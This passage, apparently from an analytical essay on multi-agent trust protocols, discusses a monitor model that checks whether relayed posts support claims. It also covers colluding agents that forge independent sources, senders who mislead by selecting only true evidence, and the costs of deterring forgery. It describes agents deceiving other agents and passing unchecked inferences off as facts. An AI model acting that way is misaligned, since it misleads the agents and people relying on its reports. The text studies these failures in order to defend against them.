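The record's steps are more useful here. "There are 13 hostages" should appear as an unchecked inference from two posts, not as something a post reported. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. This depends on the agent recognising its own inferences, and these agents often treated their guesses as facts in the posts.

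A separate check can look for this mistake. Hu and colleagues built a monitor in which another model decides whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. If the posts strongly suggest the claim but none establishes it, the monitor warns the reader, who may also answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models. These gains are less impressive than they sound, because an agent that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour. The best model with the monitor scored 76.8%. The monitor also found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims, partly because it didn't look for claims that several posts establish together.

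To learn what the sender left out, D has to search for itself or ask someone with no connection to the sender, because no check on the supplied posts can reveal it.

### Whether a protocol can be enough

The strongest argument against relying on a protocol is that it controls only messages, and D needs facts that lie beyond them: who owns the five colluders, whether a reporter visited the factory, and what the sender chose not to send. Douceur's result means that D needs an outside authority to establish who owns the colluders. A sender who misleads by selecting only true evidence will pass any check for false statements.

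*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) proves that when agents share their observations before reporting, no payment scheme based on comparing reports can make honesty strictly the best choice. If an agent already knows what all the others will report, its payment depends only on its own report. The same report then pays best whether the agent saw a factory running or stopped, so honesty can't be strictly better in both cases.

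The reply is that D only needs to make forgery unprofitable, not impossible. In the eight-agent example, the colluders need five apparent owners to defeat three honest denials, and one more for each further independent denial. If a convincing owner costs $5,000 to create, five cost $25,000, which is more than the $20,000 profit on the order. That may be enough protection for routine business decisions.

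However, forgers can reuse their false owners. If the same five owners deceive ten receivers, the cost falls to $2,500 per attack. Receivers therefore have to share their audit results, so that a forger caught once loses its identities everywhere. Reid and colleagues report that no reputation system in use resists Sybil attacks well enough to do this in an open network.

The reply also fails when the stakes are very high. With a gain of $20 million and a loss of $60,000, D would need to catch 99.7% of forgeries. A decision that valuable shouldn't depend on counting reports from strangers. Even in the factory case, when the colluders have pushed D's probability to 0.845, a telephone call that settles the matter is worth up to about $12,400 to D. Inventing more roots won't help the rival supplier against that call unless it also controls who answers the telephone.
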